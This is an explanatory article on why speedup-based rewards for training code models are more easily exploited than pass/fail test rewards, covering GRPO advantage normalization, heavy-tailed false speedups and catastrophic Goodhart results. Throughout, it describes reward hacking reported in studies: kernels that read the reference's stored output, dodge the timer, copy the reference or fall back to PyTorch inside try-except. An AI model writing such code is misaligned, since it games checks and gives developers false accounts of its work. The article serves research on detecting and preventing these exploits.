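# Why measured-speed rewards are more fragile than pass/fail test rewards

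## How test results and runtimes become rewards

Reinforcement learning on executed code trains language models to program. A computer runs the program a model writes and converts the result into a number, the reward, which an algorithm uses to adjust the model. This method needs no human grader or worked solution to imitate. Most training of this kind has aimed at correct code, with a reward that records whether a program passes a set of tests. In the last few years, several groups have also trained models to write fast code, with a reward that rises as the measured runtime falls. A model can learn to score well under either reward without doing the intended task. Rewards for measured speed are more vulnerable to this, partly because of how the reward is calculated and partly because of how runtime is measured.

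### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a program's tokens gives the probability that the model writes that program. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over programs, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's weights to make programs with higher rewards more likely.

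A round of training starts with a task, such as speeding up a slow program. The trainer draws several answers from the policy. The answers differ because the policy picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) drew sixteen answers per task in the simplest version of its set-up. A separate program, the harness, compiles each answer, runs it on test inputs and returns a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers a little more probable and low-scoring ones a little less, and the next round uses the updated policy.

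The size of the adjustment follows from a short formula. Write R(z) for the reward of program z, and π(z) for the probability that the policy writes z. Training tries to increase the expected reward J, the average of R(z) over the programs the policy writes. The direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J = E[ R(z) · ∇ log π(z) ]

where E stands for that same average and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the weights. The term ∇ log π(z) is the change in the weights that makes program z more probable. So every sampled program pulls the weights towards itself, with a force proportional to its reward. Practical algorithms refine this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Baronio and colleagues used, first compares each reward with the others in its group, so that a below-average program pushes the weights away from itself.

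The formula uses the reward as a multiplier and includes nothing else about the run. The update therefore doesn't depend on how the run earned its score, and it will reinforce a trick if the trick produced a high one.

### The two rewards

Let C be 1 if a program passes the correctness gate, meaning the check on its output, and 0 if it does not. The pass/fail reward is simply

R = C

According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), most reinforcement learning for code uses a reward of this kind, which gives a 1 only to programs that pass every test case. The known weakness of this reward is sparsity. On a hard task, all the sampled programs may fail, so every reward in the group is 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from the round.

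The speed reward multiplies C by the speedup. With t for the runtime of the candidate program and t_ref for the runtime of a reference program that does the same work,

R = C × (t_ref / t)

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) used this reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* to train a model that rewrites slow C++ programs, with the original program as the reference. An incorrect rewrite earns 0 however fast it runs, and a model that copies its input earns 1. They measured both runtimes on a simulated processor, which gives the same program the same time on every run. Systems that train on real graphics processors usually measure runtime with a clock.

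Because t is in the denominator, halving the runtime doubles the reward. With a 2-millisecond reference, cutting the runtime from 2 milliseconds to 1 raises the reward by 1, cutting it to 0.5 adds another 2, and cutting it to 0.25 adds another 4. As t approaches zero, the reward grows without limit.

Developers calculate speed rewards in different ways. Baronio and colleagues add a fixed 0.3 for correctness to the speedup, so a correct program running at half the reference speed earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. KBench, a set of 400 tasks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses no reference program and rewards the raw rate of computation or data transfer, explicitly without a cap. Dividing by a reference runtime puts tasks that take microseconds and tasks that take minutes on roughly the same scale. However, *RLPF* (2026) objects that tasks also differ in how much room for improvement they leave,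 so a speedup of 3 may be routine on one problem and remarkable on another.

### Why developers reward speed at all

The reward R = C does not depend on the runtime t. Tests in competitive programming commonly have a time limit, which fails programs that exceed it, but a correct program that finishes just inside the limit still gets the same reward as one that finishes a hundred times sooner. Training on such a reward can therefore produce code that is reliably correct but quite slow. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cite SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which models have to speed up existing software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct changes 81% of the time on this benchmark but achieved only 4.1% of the human experts' speedup.

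The gap between correct code and fast code matters most in kernels, the small programs that run single computations on a graphics processor (GPU). Kernels perform operations such as matrix multiplication and attention, which take up most of the running time of large language models. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that the throughput and cost of an AI system often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the peak speed of its hardware. A correct kernel may therefore be of little use if it is slow. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, given five tries per task, wrote correct kernels for 99% of the tasks in one tier of a benchmark. On average, these kernels ran at 0.65 times the speed of the standard library code they were meant to replace.

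A second reason is that a model can keep learning from a graded reward after it passes the tests on every try. At that point, all the pass/fail rewards in a group equal 1 and give the model nothing more to learn from, but a graded reward still separates a good program from a better one. Baronio and colleagues describe speedup as a continuous goal, unlike passing unit tests or producing an acceptable proof. Human performance engineers also work towards it through many rounds of measuring and rewriting. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, adds that a continuous score reveals small declines in a model's performance that a binary one would hide. These advantages remain despite the fragility discussed below.

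### One task, scored both ways

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 kernel-writing tasks, which several groups have since used for training as well as evaluation. Each task supplies a reference class named Model, written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In one example, the reference uses one line of PyTorch to multiply a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The task also includes a function that generates random matrices of these shapes. The policy has to write a class named ModelNew that computes the same product faster, typically by writing its own kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs.

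The harness first compiles the candidate. If that fails, C is 0 and the evaluation stops. Otherwise the harness generates five sets of random inputs, runs Model and ModelNew on each, and compares the results.

It cannot ask for identical results. Every number in the output is a sum of 131,072 products, and since a computer rounds as it adds, a kernel that adds the same products in a different order arrives at a slightly different sum. A tolerance allows for this. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use for ordinary 32-bit numbers, an output entry o matches the reference entry y if

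|o − y| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |y|

so that an entry of 300, an unremarkable size for this task, may be off by about 0.3. The tolerance is a choice, and it varies from one harness to another. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives KernelBench's original value as 0.01 and tightens it to 0.0001.

A program can pass this check without being correct. Ouyang and colleagues say they use tests instead of proving that the two programs agree because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike on all inputs. C = 1 therefore means only that the outputs agreed, within the tolerance, on five random draws of matrices with one fixed shape.

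The pass/fail reward needs no further steps, but for the speed reward the harness also times the kernel. It first runs the candidate three times without timing it, so that the processor settles into a steady state. It then runs the candidate a hundred more times, with the GPU recording a timestamp at the start and end of each run. The mean of these hundred runtimes is t, and the same procedure applied to Model gives t_ref. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2. Barnes computes the speed reward defined above directly from the output of such a pipeline, but uses the median of the timed runs instead of the mean.

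Suppose the policy has written four candidates for the matrix task and the reference takes 2 milliseconds. The runtimes in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Output check | Runtime | Pass/fail reward | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that skips part of the sum | fails | not timed | 0 | 0 |
| Simple kernel, one output entry per thread | passes | 4 ms | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kernel as fast as the PyTorch routine | passes | 2 ms | 1 | 1 |
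| Kernel that reuses data in fast memory | passes | 1 ms | 1 | 2 |

The three correct kernels have equal influence on the weight update under the pass/fail reward. The speed reward gives the 1-millisecond kernel four times as much influence as the 4-millisecond one, which suits a developer who wants fast kernels.

### What "fragile" means

An exploit is code that raises the reward without doing the intended work faster. Under a pass/fail reward, which ignores speed, this means code that passes without doing the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes an exploit that succeeds under both rewards. The kernel computes nothing, but it passes because the harness reads its output from the region of memory where the reference's correct output is already stored. If this kernel is added to the example and timed at 0.02 milliseconds, its pass/fail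 reward is 1, the same as for any kernel that does the work, but its speed reward is 2 / 0.02 = 100.

No kernel that does the full computation could earn that much. The same update recommends comparing suspicious runtimes with the limits of the hardware. The two input matrices together occupy about 268 megabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads at most 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, so it needs at least 0.08 milliseconds to fetch them. A genuine speedup over the 2-millisecond reference therefore cannot exceed 25 on that chip, but the formula has no such limit and returns 100.

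To call a reward fragile can mean two different things. It can mean that training finds exploits easily: among the programs the policy is likely to write, a fair number score more than they deserve. Or it can mean that a single exploit, once it has turned up among the samples, moves the trained model a long way. The gradient formula shows how these combine, since the total pull of any type of program is roughly its probability times its reward. An exploit that appears once in a thousand samples and earns 100 pulls as hard as honest kernels that appear once in ten and earn 1. Cut the exploit's reward to 1 and its pull falls to a hundredth of theirs. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group before it uses them, so for that algorithm the multiplication is only a first approximation.)

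A reward can be fragile in one of these two senses and sturdy in the other. Sloppy tests make a pass/fail reward very easy to exploit, but each exploit earns no more than an honest solution. Those exploits can still do harm, because on a hard task an exploit may be the only thing that passes. A speed reward with a careful harness might let through only one exploit in a million samples, yet that one could still do serious damage. Evidence about how often models cheat helps show how easy exploits are to find, but not how much damage they do.

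The two rewards differ in three ways. First, the pass/fail reward, R = C, is either 0 or 1, while the speed reward, R = C × (t_ref / t), has no upper bound. Second, C comes from comparing outputs, which normally gives the same result when repeated, while t is measured as the candidate code runs, and that code can affect the reading. Third, correctness is the whole of the pass/fail reward, but in the speed reward it is a condition that must be met before speed counts. A reward can have some of these properties without the others. For example, fast_1, the score that Ouyang and colleagues report for KernelBench, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is both correct and faster than the reference, so it depends on measured time but cannot exceed 1.

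## How one outlier speedup can dominate a training update

GRPO's comparison of each reward with the others in its group produces a number called the advantage. If a group contains G answers, and answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation (std) are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes a program more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token of a program gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the line that fools the timer exactly as much as the ordinary code around it.

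Because of this step, a speedup of 100 does not affect the update a hundred times as much as a speedup of 1. But the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group, so a single extreme reward changes every other program's advantage.

### One exploit among eight kernels

Suppose the policy writes eight kernels for the matrix task. Two fail the output check and earn 0. Five are correct, with genuine speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The eighth is no faster than the reference, but it does its work where the timer doesn't measure it, so the harness reports a speedup of 18. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a false speedup of this size, which its model's kernels obtained through a timing loophole. Comparing the measured speedup with the hardware's limits would not expose the error, because memory speed alone would allow a speedup of up to 25 on this task.

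The eight rewards have a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 5.69. The table compares the resulting advantages with those the same kernels would get if the timer had correctly measured the exploit at 1.0, and with those they get under the pass/fail reward.

| Kernel | Measured speed reward | Advantage | Advantage with correct timing | Advantage under pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two incorrect kernels | 0 | −0.53 | −1.66 | −1.73 |
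| Honest, 1.0× | 1.0 | −0.35 | +0.21 | +0.58 |
| Honest, 1.1× | 1.1 | −0.34 | +0.40 | +0.58 |
| Honest, 1.2× | 1.2 | −0.32 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Honest, 1.3× | 1.3 | −0.30 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| Honest, 1.5× | 1.5 | −0.27 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Exploit | 18 | +2.63 | +0.21 | +0.58 |

This update makes only the exploit more likely. The 1.5× kernel is the fastest legitimate program in the group and would have had the highest advantage with correct timing, but the update makes it less likely.

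The pass/fail reward also reinforces the exploit, since the exploit passed the check, but only as much as each of the five legitimate kernels. The exploit therefore receives a sixth of the group's positive reinforcement, rather than all of it as under the speed reward.

Under a pass/fail reward, an exploit that passes gains less as more of the other programs pass. Under the formulas in Bay and Yearick (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, each passing program gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) when k of the G programs pass. In a group of eight, that is 2.65 for an exploit that passes alone, 1 if half the group passes, and 0 if every program passes. With a speed reward, an exploit with a measured speedup of 18 gets about 2.6 in all of these cases. The two rewards therefore differ most on tasks that the model already solves reliably, where the pass/fail reward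 no longer changes the model but the speed reward still gives an exploit nearly the largest advantage possible.

Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems with groups of eight and reversed the sign of randomly chosen advantages. Reversing 5% of them lowered final accuracy by about 4%. In the example above, the exploit reverses five signs out of eight, so one such group in every twelve would be enough to reach 5%. The damage might well be worse than in Kim's experiment, because these reversals all favour the exploit over correct code, whereas Kim's were random.

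### The limit on a single program's advantage

An advantage of 2.63 is almost the highest possible in a group of eight. To see why, call the exploit's advantage a. Subtracting the mean makes the advantages sum to zero, so the other G − 1 advantages sum to −a. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squares of all the advantages sum to G. When several numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the squares of the other advantages add up to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

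a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G

The left side equals a² × G/(G − 1), which gives a² ≤ G − 1, or

a ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit is 2.65 for eight programs and 3.87 for sixteen. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the standard deviation, which lowers the limit slightly, to (G − 1)/√G.

The limit on an advantage depends on how many samples the algorithm normalizes together, which may be more than the number of answers per task. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on tasks with up to 50 steps, using software that pooled the individual steps of four attempts. With about 200 samples in the pool, the limit was about 14, and Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9. The pool also grows when a model revises its kernels over several turns. In their main training run, Baronio and colleagues normalized over sixteen attempts of four turns each, or 64 samples,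 for which the limit is 7.9.

Dividing by the standard deviation does protect against huge rewards. If the harness had measured the exploit at 100 instead of 18, its advantage would have risen only from 2.63 to 2.65. But the division also shrinks the differences between the other kernels. With the exploit at 18, the 1.5× kernel's advantage is 0.26 higher than that of the incorrect kernels, compared with 2.80 higher under correct timing. At 100, the gap is only 0.05, so training treats the best legitimate kernel almost the same as a kernel with wrong output.

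*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in general. As one reward grows, its advantage approaches √(G − 1), the other advantages all approach −1/√(G − 1), and the differences among them vanish. The paper also measures the effect on a reward model's scores for answers to mathematics problems. In 5,000 groups of sixteen answers, the researchers shifted one score at a time by up to sixteen standard deviations. Under the usual formula, the divisor grew 28-fold and only 3.5% of the contrast among the untouched answers survived.

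Subtracting the median instead of the mean puts the 1.5× kernel back above the baseline, because a single outlier barely moves the median, which is 1.15 for these eight rewards. But the result still depends on the divisor. Dividing by the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the median, which is 5.99 here, gives the 1.5× kernel only +0.06 and the exploit +2.81. Kim instead divides by the median distance from the median, which also resists outliers. This divisor is 0.25 here, which raises the 1.5× kernel to +1.4 but the exploit to +67.

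Li, Tian and colleagues showed that with any choice of baseline and common divisor, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the contrast among the other answers disappears. Avoiding both requires changing the extreme values themselves, such as by capping them. Kim did not face this problem, as his method was meant for mathematics problems and small groups.

Division by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. *TreeRPO* (2025) gives the example of rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, which produce identical advantages. An exploit therefore doesn't need a large speedup to get a large advantage. If seven legitimate kernels run exactly as fast as the reference and the eighth appears 5% faster because of an exploit, its advantage is 2.65, the maximum possible in a group of eight. Under pass/fail, all eight kernels pass, so every advantage is zero.

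### Advantages without the standard deviation

Because of this distortion, some developers subtract the mean but skip the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on graded rewards improved faster and reached higher scores when its advantages were multiplied by a fixed number instead of divided by each group's standard deviation. For a speed reward, though, skipping the division also removes the √(G − 1) limit.

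Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, left out the division when they trained models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. They compare each program with the average of the other programs in its group, which is known as a leave-one-out baseline. Writing b_i for the average of the other G − 1 rewards, the advantage is

A_i = r_i − b_i

This differs from subtracting the ordinary mean only by a constant factor. The rewards of the group sum to r_i + (G − 1) × b_i, so the mean is that sum divided by G, and a line of algebra gives

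r_i − b_i = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − mean)

The factor corrects a small bias. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the program being scored. The ordinary mean includes that program's own reward, which multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G. With a fixed group size, a slightly higher learning rate would make up for this. But Liu and colleagues let the model revise its kernel over three turns, and some attempts drop out along the way, so their groups vary in size.

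They also point out that leaving a program out of its own baseline gives a rare success on a hard task a stronger signal. The formula does the same for a rare exploit. In the example, the other seven rewards average 0.87, so the exploit's advantage is 18 − 0.87 = 17.13. At a measured speedup of 100, it would be 99.13. With the exploit at 18, the 1.5× kernel gets an advantage of −1.73 and the 1.0× kernel gets −2.30. The gaps between the honest kernels remain, but training still pushes the model away from all of them.

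An advantage this large also affects other tasks, because one update usually combines several. Baronio and colleagues train on eight tasks at a time. Suppose seven of the eight groups look like the correctly timed version of the example and the eighth contains the exploit. The sum of the absolute values of a task's advantages roughly measures how much that task influences the update. With leave-one-out advantages, the exploited task accounts for 55% of the total across all eight tasks at a measured speedup of 18, and it would account for 87% at a speedup of 100. With division by the standard deviation, its share at a speedup of 18 is 10%.

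Under a pass/fail reward, a leave-one-out advantage cannot exceed 1. A program reaches 1 only if it passes and all the others fail. In the example, the exploit's advantage is 0.29.

Other common safeguards don't restore the balance between tasks. GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, 28% in Baronio and colleagues' version. That limit has no effect on the first step after sampling, when no probability has changed yet. Baronio and colleagues also scale down any update whose overall size exceeds a threshold, but this shrinks every task's contribution by the same proportion, so the exploit's share of the update stays the same.

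Liu and colleagues capped the speedup at 3 because rare timing errors would otherwise have produced excessive rewards. They found that training still needed a separate check for exploits, which rejects any program that never runs a Triton kernel. Without this check, progress stopped after about 50 steps. One reason may be that their method adds the full rewards of later turns to the scores of earlier ones. If a model produces an exploit in the third turn, training also reinforces the kernels from its first two turns.

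### When the exploit is the only success

The pass/fail reward doesn't provide this protection on a task that the model cannot solve. Suppose seven of eight kernels fail and the eighth is an exploit. The rewards are seven zeros and a 1 under pass/fail, or seven zeros and an 18 under the speed reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the exploit gets the maximum advantage of 2.65 in both cases.

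Baronio and colleagues think this happened in their early experiments with small models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, often avoided writing a working kernel. Some of its programs copied the PyTorch reference. Others put a broken kernel inside a try-except statement that ran PyTorch's own routine when the kernel failed. Still others inherited the reference class, so that the original method ran. The model failed to learn the task. Their explanation is that these programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so normalization reinforced them disproportionately. In their groups of sixteen, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87.

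None of these tricks requires a false time measurement. A program that copies the reference runs at the reference's speed, so it earns only 1.3 under Baronio and colleagues' reward, which adds 0.3 for correctness to the speedup. If every other program in the group fails, the copy still gets the maximum advantage. When the group also contains an honest kernel, the speed reward is somewhat worse than pass/fail, because a beginner's kernel is usually slower than PyTorch and so earns less than the copy. In a group of sixteen with one copy of the reference, one honest kernel at half the reference speed and fourteen failures, the copy gets an advantage of 3.26 and the honest kernel 1.87. Pass/fail would give each of them 2.65.

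Baronio and colleagues did not test their explanation by training the small model without normalization, but Wang ran such a test on a different task. Wang's agents had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. They received 10 points for success and a small bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. When all the attempts in a group failed, most of the differences between their rewards came from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation made these small differences count as much as differences in task success. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Reducing the bonus's weight to a tenth of that did not help, since the division cancels the weight. Removing only the division restored the success rate of agents trained without the bonus. This makes Baronio and colleagues' explanation more plausible,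 because it shows that normalization alone can turn a minor source of reward into the main thing a model learns.

No single setting is best for both huge and modest exploits. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of an exploit with a huge speedup, but magnifies a modest one that is the only success in its group. Without the division, the modest exploit gets only its own small reward, but the huge one can dominate the update. *TRiMS* (2026) proposes a compromise for pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch so that a lone success in one group gets a smaller boost. With speed rewards, an extreme speedup would also increase that shared divisor and shrink the advantages on every task in the batch.

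Baronio and colleagues instead changed the model and the rules. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that writes a correct kernel more often. Under the formula for pass/fail advantages, each additional honest success lowers the advantage an exploit can get. In a group of sixteen, that advantage is 3.87 when only the exploit passes and 1 when half the group passes. But honest successes were still scarce, because before training only 11% of QwQ-32B's attempts on the evaluation tasks led to a correct kernel, even with eight turns each.

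The stronger model also avoided the work in a subtler way. On tasks that combine several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained the words "try", "except" or "pass". These rules are crude and may reject some legitimate code, but an exploit they catch can no longer be the only program rewarded in its group.

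### High scorers as examples in later prompts

In most systems, a score affects the model only through the weight update. CUDA-L1, a system by Li, Wang and colleagues, also uses scores in prompting. It stores every successful program with its speedup and includes two of these programs in each new prompt. The model must explain which of the two is faster and why, then write a better one.

CUDA-L1 prefers high scorers when it selects the examples. It sorts the stored programs into buckets by score and draws two different buckets, where a bucket with average score s has a weight of

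exp((s − μ)/τ)

Here μ is the average over all buckets, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. The system then picks a program at random from each of the two chosen buckets. Li, Wang and colleagues subtract μ to keep large scores from dominating the selection, but this changes every weight by the same factor and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 1, a bucket with a score of 18 is about 15 million times as likely to be chosen in a single draw as one with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 5, it is 27 times as likely. An exploit that entered the store with a score of 18 would therefore appear as the example to learn from in a large share of the later prompts for its task.

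The √(G − 1) limit does not apply to this route, because it restricts only how far an exploit can move the weights in one update. A stored exploit can influence new programs for as long as it remains in the store. Pass/fail scores would reduce this risk, because every stored program would score 1 and selection by score would not favour the exploit.

The CUDA-L1 results suggest that the examples have a considerable effect. With high-scoring examples in its prompts, the trained system sped up 226 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, and its average speedup over the whole benchmark was 3.12x. It sped up 186 tasks with randomly chosen examples, and 207 when trained with ordinary GRPO and no examples. Examples can have a large effect even if the weights never change. DeepSeek-R1 sped up 18 tasks without examples and 162 in an evolutionary search that kept showing it the best programs so far, though some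 of that gain must come from the repeated attempts. These figures measure the benefit of good examples, but a model that learns this readily from the programs in its prompt would presumably pick up a trick from them too.

Li, Wang and colleagues limit extreme rewards and have a second model inspect any program whose score jumps sharply, giving it the three most similar known exploits for comparison. If a speedup exceeds 3x or is more than double the previous record, they also measure it again on another GPU of the same type and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%. The repeat measurement catches random timing errors, but an exploit that distorts the timing in the same way on every run will pass.

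## What a reward without a ceiling does under prolonged training

One update changes a model only slightly, but training repeats the update thousands of times, so the lasting effect of a reward depends on the policy these updates approach. Under a speed reward, that policy depends heavily on the highest scores any program can get, even if the programs that get them are very rare at the start.

### Why false speedups have a heavy tail

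The speedup is t_ref / t, so it exceeds a value s whenever the measured time t falls below t_ref / s. Suppose that measured times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and write f(0) for their probability density at zero. For large s, the probability of so short a time is roughly this density multiplied by the width of the interval:

P(speedup > s) ≈ f(0) × t_ref / s

This probability shrinks very slowly as s grows. In the matrix task, where the reference takes 2 milliseconds, suppose the timer goes wrong for one program in a thousand and then returns any time between 0 and 2 milliseconds with equal probability. The formula gives a probability of 0.001 / s, so one program in 100,000 gets a false speedup above 100, and one in a million gets one above 1,000. Since a false speedup ten times as large is only ten times as rare, those between 100 and 1,000 add as much to the expected reward as those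 between 10 and 100. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the speedup has no finite mean.

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of s. A tail of 1/s meets this definition. The tail can be heavy even if the density at zero time is zero. For example, if the density falls to zero in proportion to t, the tail shrinks as 1/s², which is heavy but gives a finite mean. The tail is light only if near-zero times are exponentially rare or impossible.

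Averaging over the hundred timed runs removes some of these errors. If errors affected each run independently, the mean could approach zero only if all hundred readings did, and the tail would shrink as 1/s¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. But neither averaging nor repeating the measurement removes an exploit's error if it is the same on every run. Heavy tails in the reward are therefore more likely to come from exploits and persistent faults than from random jitter.

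The clock's resolution limits how large a measured speedup can be. If the smallest non-zero reading is half a microsecond, no measured speedup on the matrix task can exceed 4,000. Memory limits genuine speedups to about 25 on an H100, so any score between 25 and 4,000 must be an error.

Other tasks allow larger speedups. Li, Wang and colleagues report a genuine 64-fold speedup on a KernelBench task whose reference multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one. Their model's kernel skipped all the multiplications by zero. Across the benchmark, their system's median speedup was 1.42-fold and its highest was 120-fold. The kernel with the highest speedup accounts for about 15% of the 3.12-fold average. A very large speedup can therefore be real, but usually only if most of the reference's running time goes to unnecessary work.

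### Catastrophic Goodhart

A common safeguard against faulty rewards is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting policy. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(z) × log(π(z) / π₀(z))

where the sum runs over all programs z. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β × D(π‖π₀), and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that the reward is accurate enough for the kinds of answers the starting model writes, so that a model that stays close to it will not find many errors to exploit.

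In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this hope is justified. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's preferences. They write the reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. For a speed reward, V would be the true speedup, so the earlier exploit with a false speedup of 18 has V = 1 and X = 17.

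Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution. It proves that another distribution exists with a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. The proof constructs it. Choose a high threshold s and a desired gain c, raise the total probability of outcomes above s to c/s, and scale down the rest to make room. Each outcome above the threshold is worth more than s, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

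(c/s) × log(1 / P(outcome > s))

where the probability is the original one. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than s, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

The false speedups above show how a policy can raise its expected reward with little KL divergence. To raise it by 10 using speedups above 100, the policy must write such programs a tenth of the time instead of once in 100,000, which gives a KL divergence of 0.83. With speedups above 1,000, it needs them only once in a hundred samples, and the divergence falls to 0.08. KL divergence is an average over what the new policy writes, so a drastic change to one program in a hundred adds little to it. By contrast, if speedups followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, raising the mean by 10 would require a divergence of at least 200.

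Theorem 2 shows that with light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and a divergence near zero allows almost no gain. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which build their answers token by token. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, some policies very close to the starting model earn an enormous reward while their true utility is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Theorem 4, by contrast, shows that the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit.

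A reward with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The clock's resolution also sets a maximum on a speed reward, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A speed reward that can reach 4,000, when legitimate kernels score about 1.5, seems to qualify.

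### How far the theorems apply

Theorems 1 to 3 show that bad policies exist near the starting model, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true utility might grow too. They also tested two open reward models on random strings of tokens and on text written by a language model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest gains, on text that the starting model would almost never write. They did not study runtimes, though, and the case for heavy tails in speed rewards rests on dividing by t, which reward models don't do.

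El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar result without reference to any training method. They proved that whether pursuing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

Theorem 4 also assumes that error and utility are independent, which is doubtful for kernels, since an exploit usually replaces honest optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error were both normally distributed and the goal varied more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores still raised the goal, whether or not the two were related. They then constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error that tended to be largest where the goal was smallest. In that case, selecting for higher scores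 drove the goal to its minimum. If timing exploits resemble this second case, optimizing the measured speedup could leave a model writing worse kernels than it did before training.

The closest experimental evidence comes from chat models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a small reward model. In some runs they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which made the extremes far larger without changing the ranking of the answers. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was never used for training. With the stretched scores, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the score from the stronger reward model rose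 at first and then collapsed. Since the ranking was unchanged, the size of the extreme scores alone must have made the difference.

They had more success with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a program's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The stronger model's score then rose and levelled off. But their theoretical guarantee for this penalty requires a tail that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−s^θ) for some positive θ. A tail of 1/s shrinks more slowly, so the guarantee would not cover a speedup whose measured time can approach zero.

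### The best policy under a KL penalty

The existence theorems leave open how much of an exploit a policy ends up with. For a given β, a short calculation gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each program's probability to zero:

R(z) − β × (log(π(z) / π₀(z)) + 1) + λ = 0

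The constant λ is the same for every program and ensures that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for π(z) gives

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × exp(R(z) / β)

so the best policy multiplies each program's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling works only if the sum is finite. A heavy-tailed reward without a limit makes it infinite for every β, in which case no best policy exists and a stronger penalty does not help.

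With a finite top score, the formula gives definite answers. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit with probability 0.0001 and otherwise writes honest kernels with a speedup of 1.5. Dividing the formula for the exploit by the formula for the honest kernels gives the odds of the exploit under the best policy:

odds = (0.0001 / 0.9999) × exp((R_exploit − R_honest) / β)

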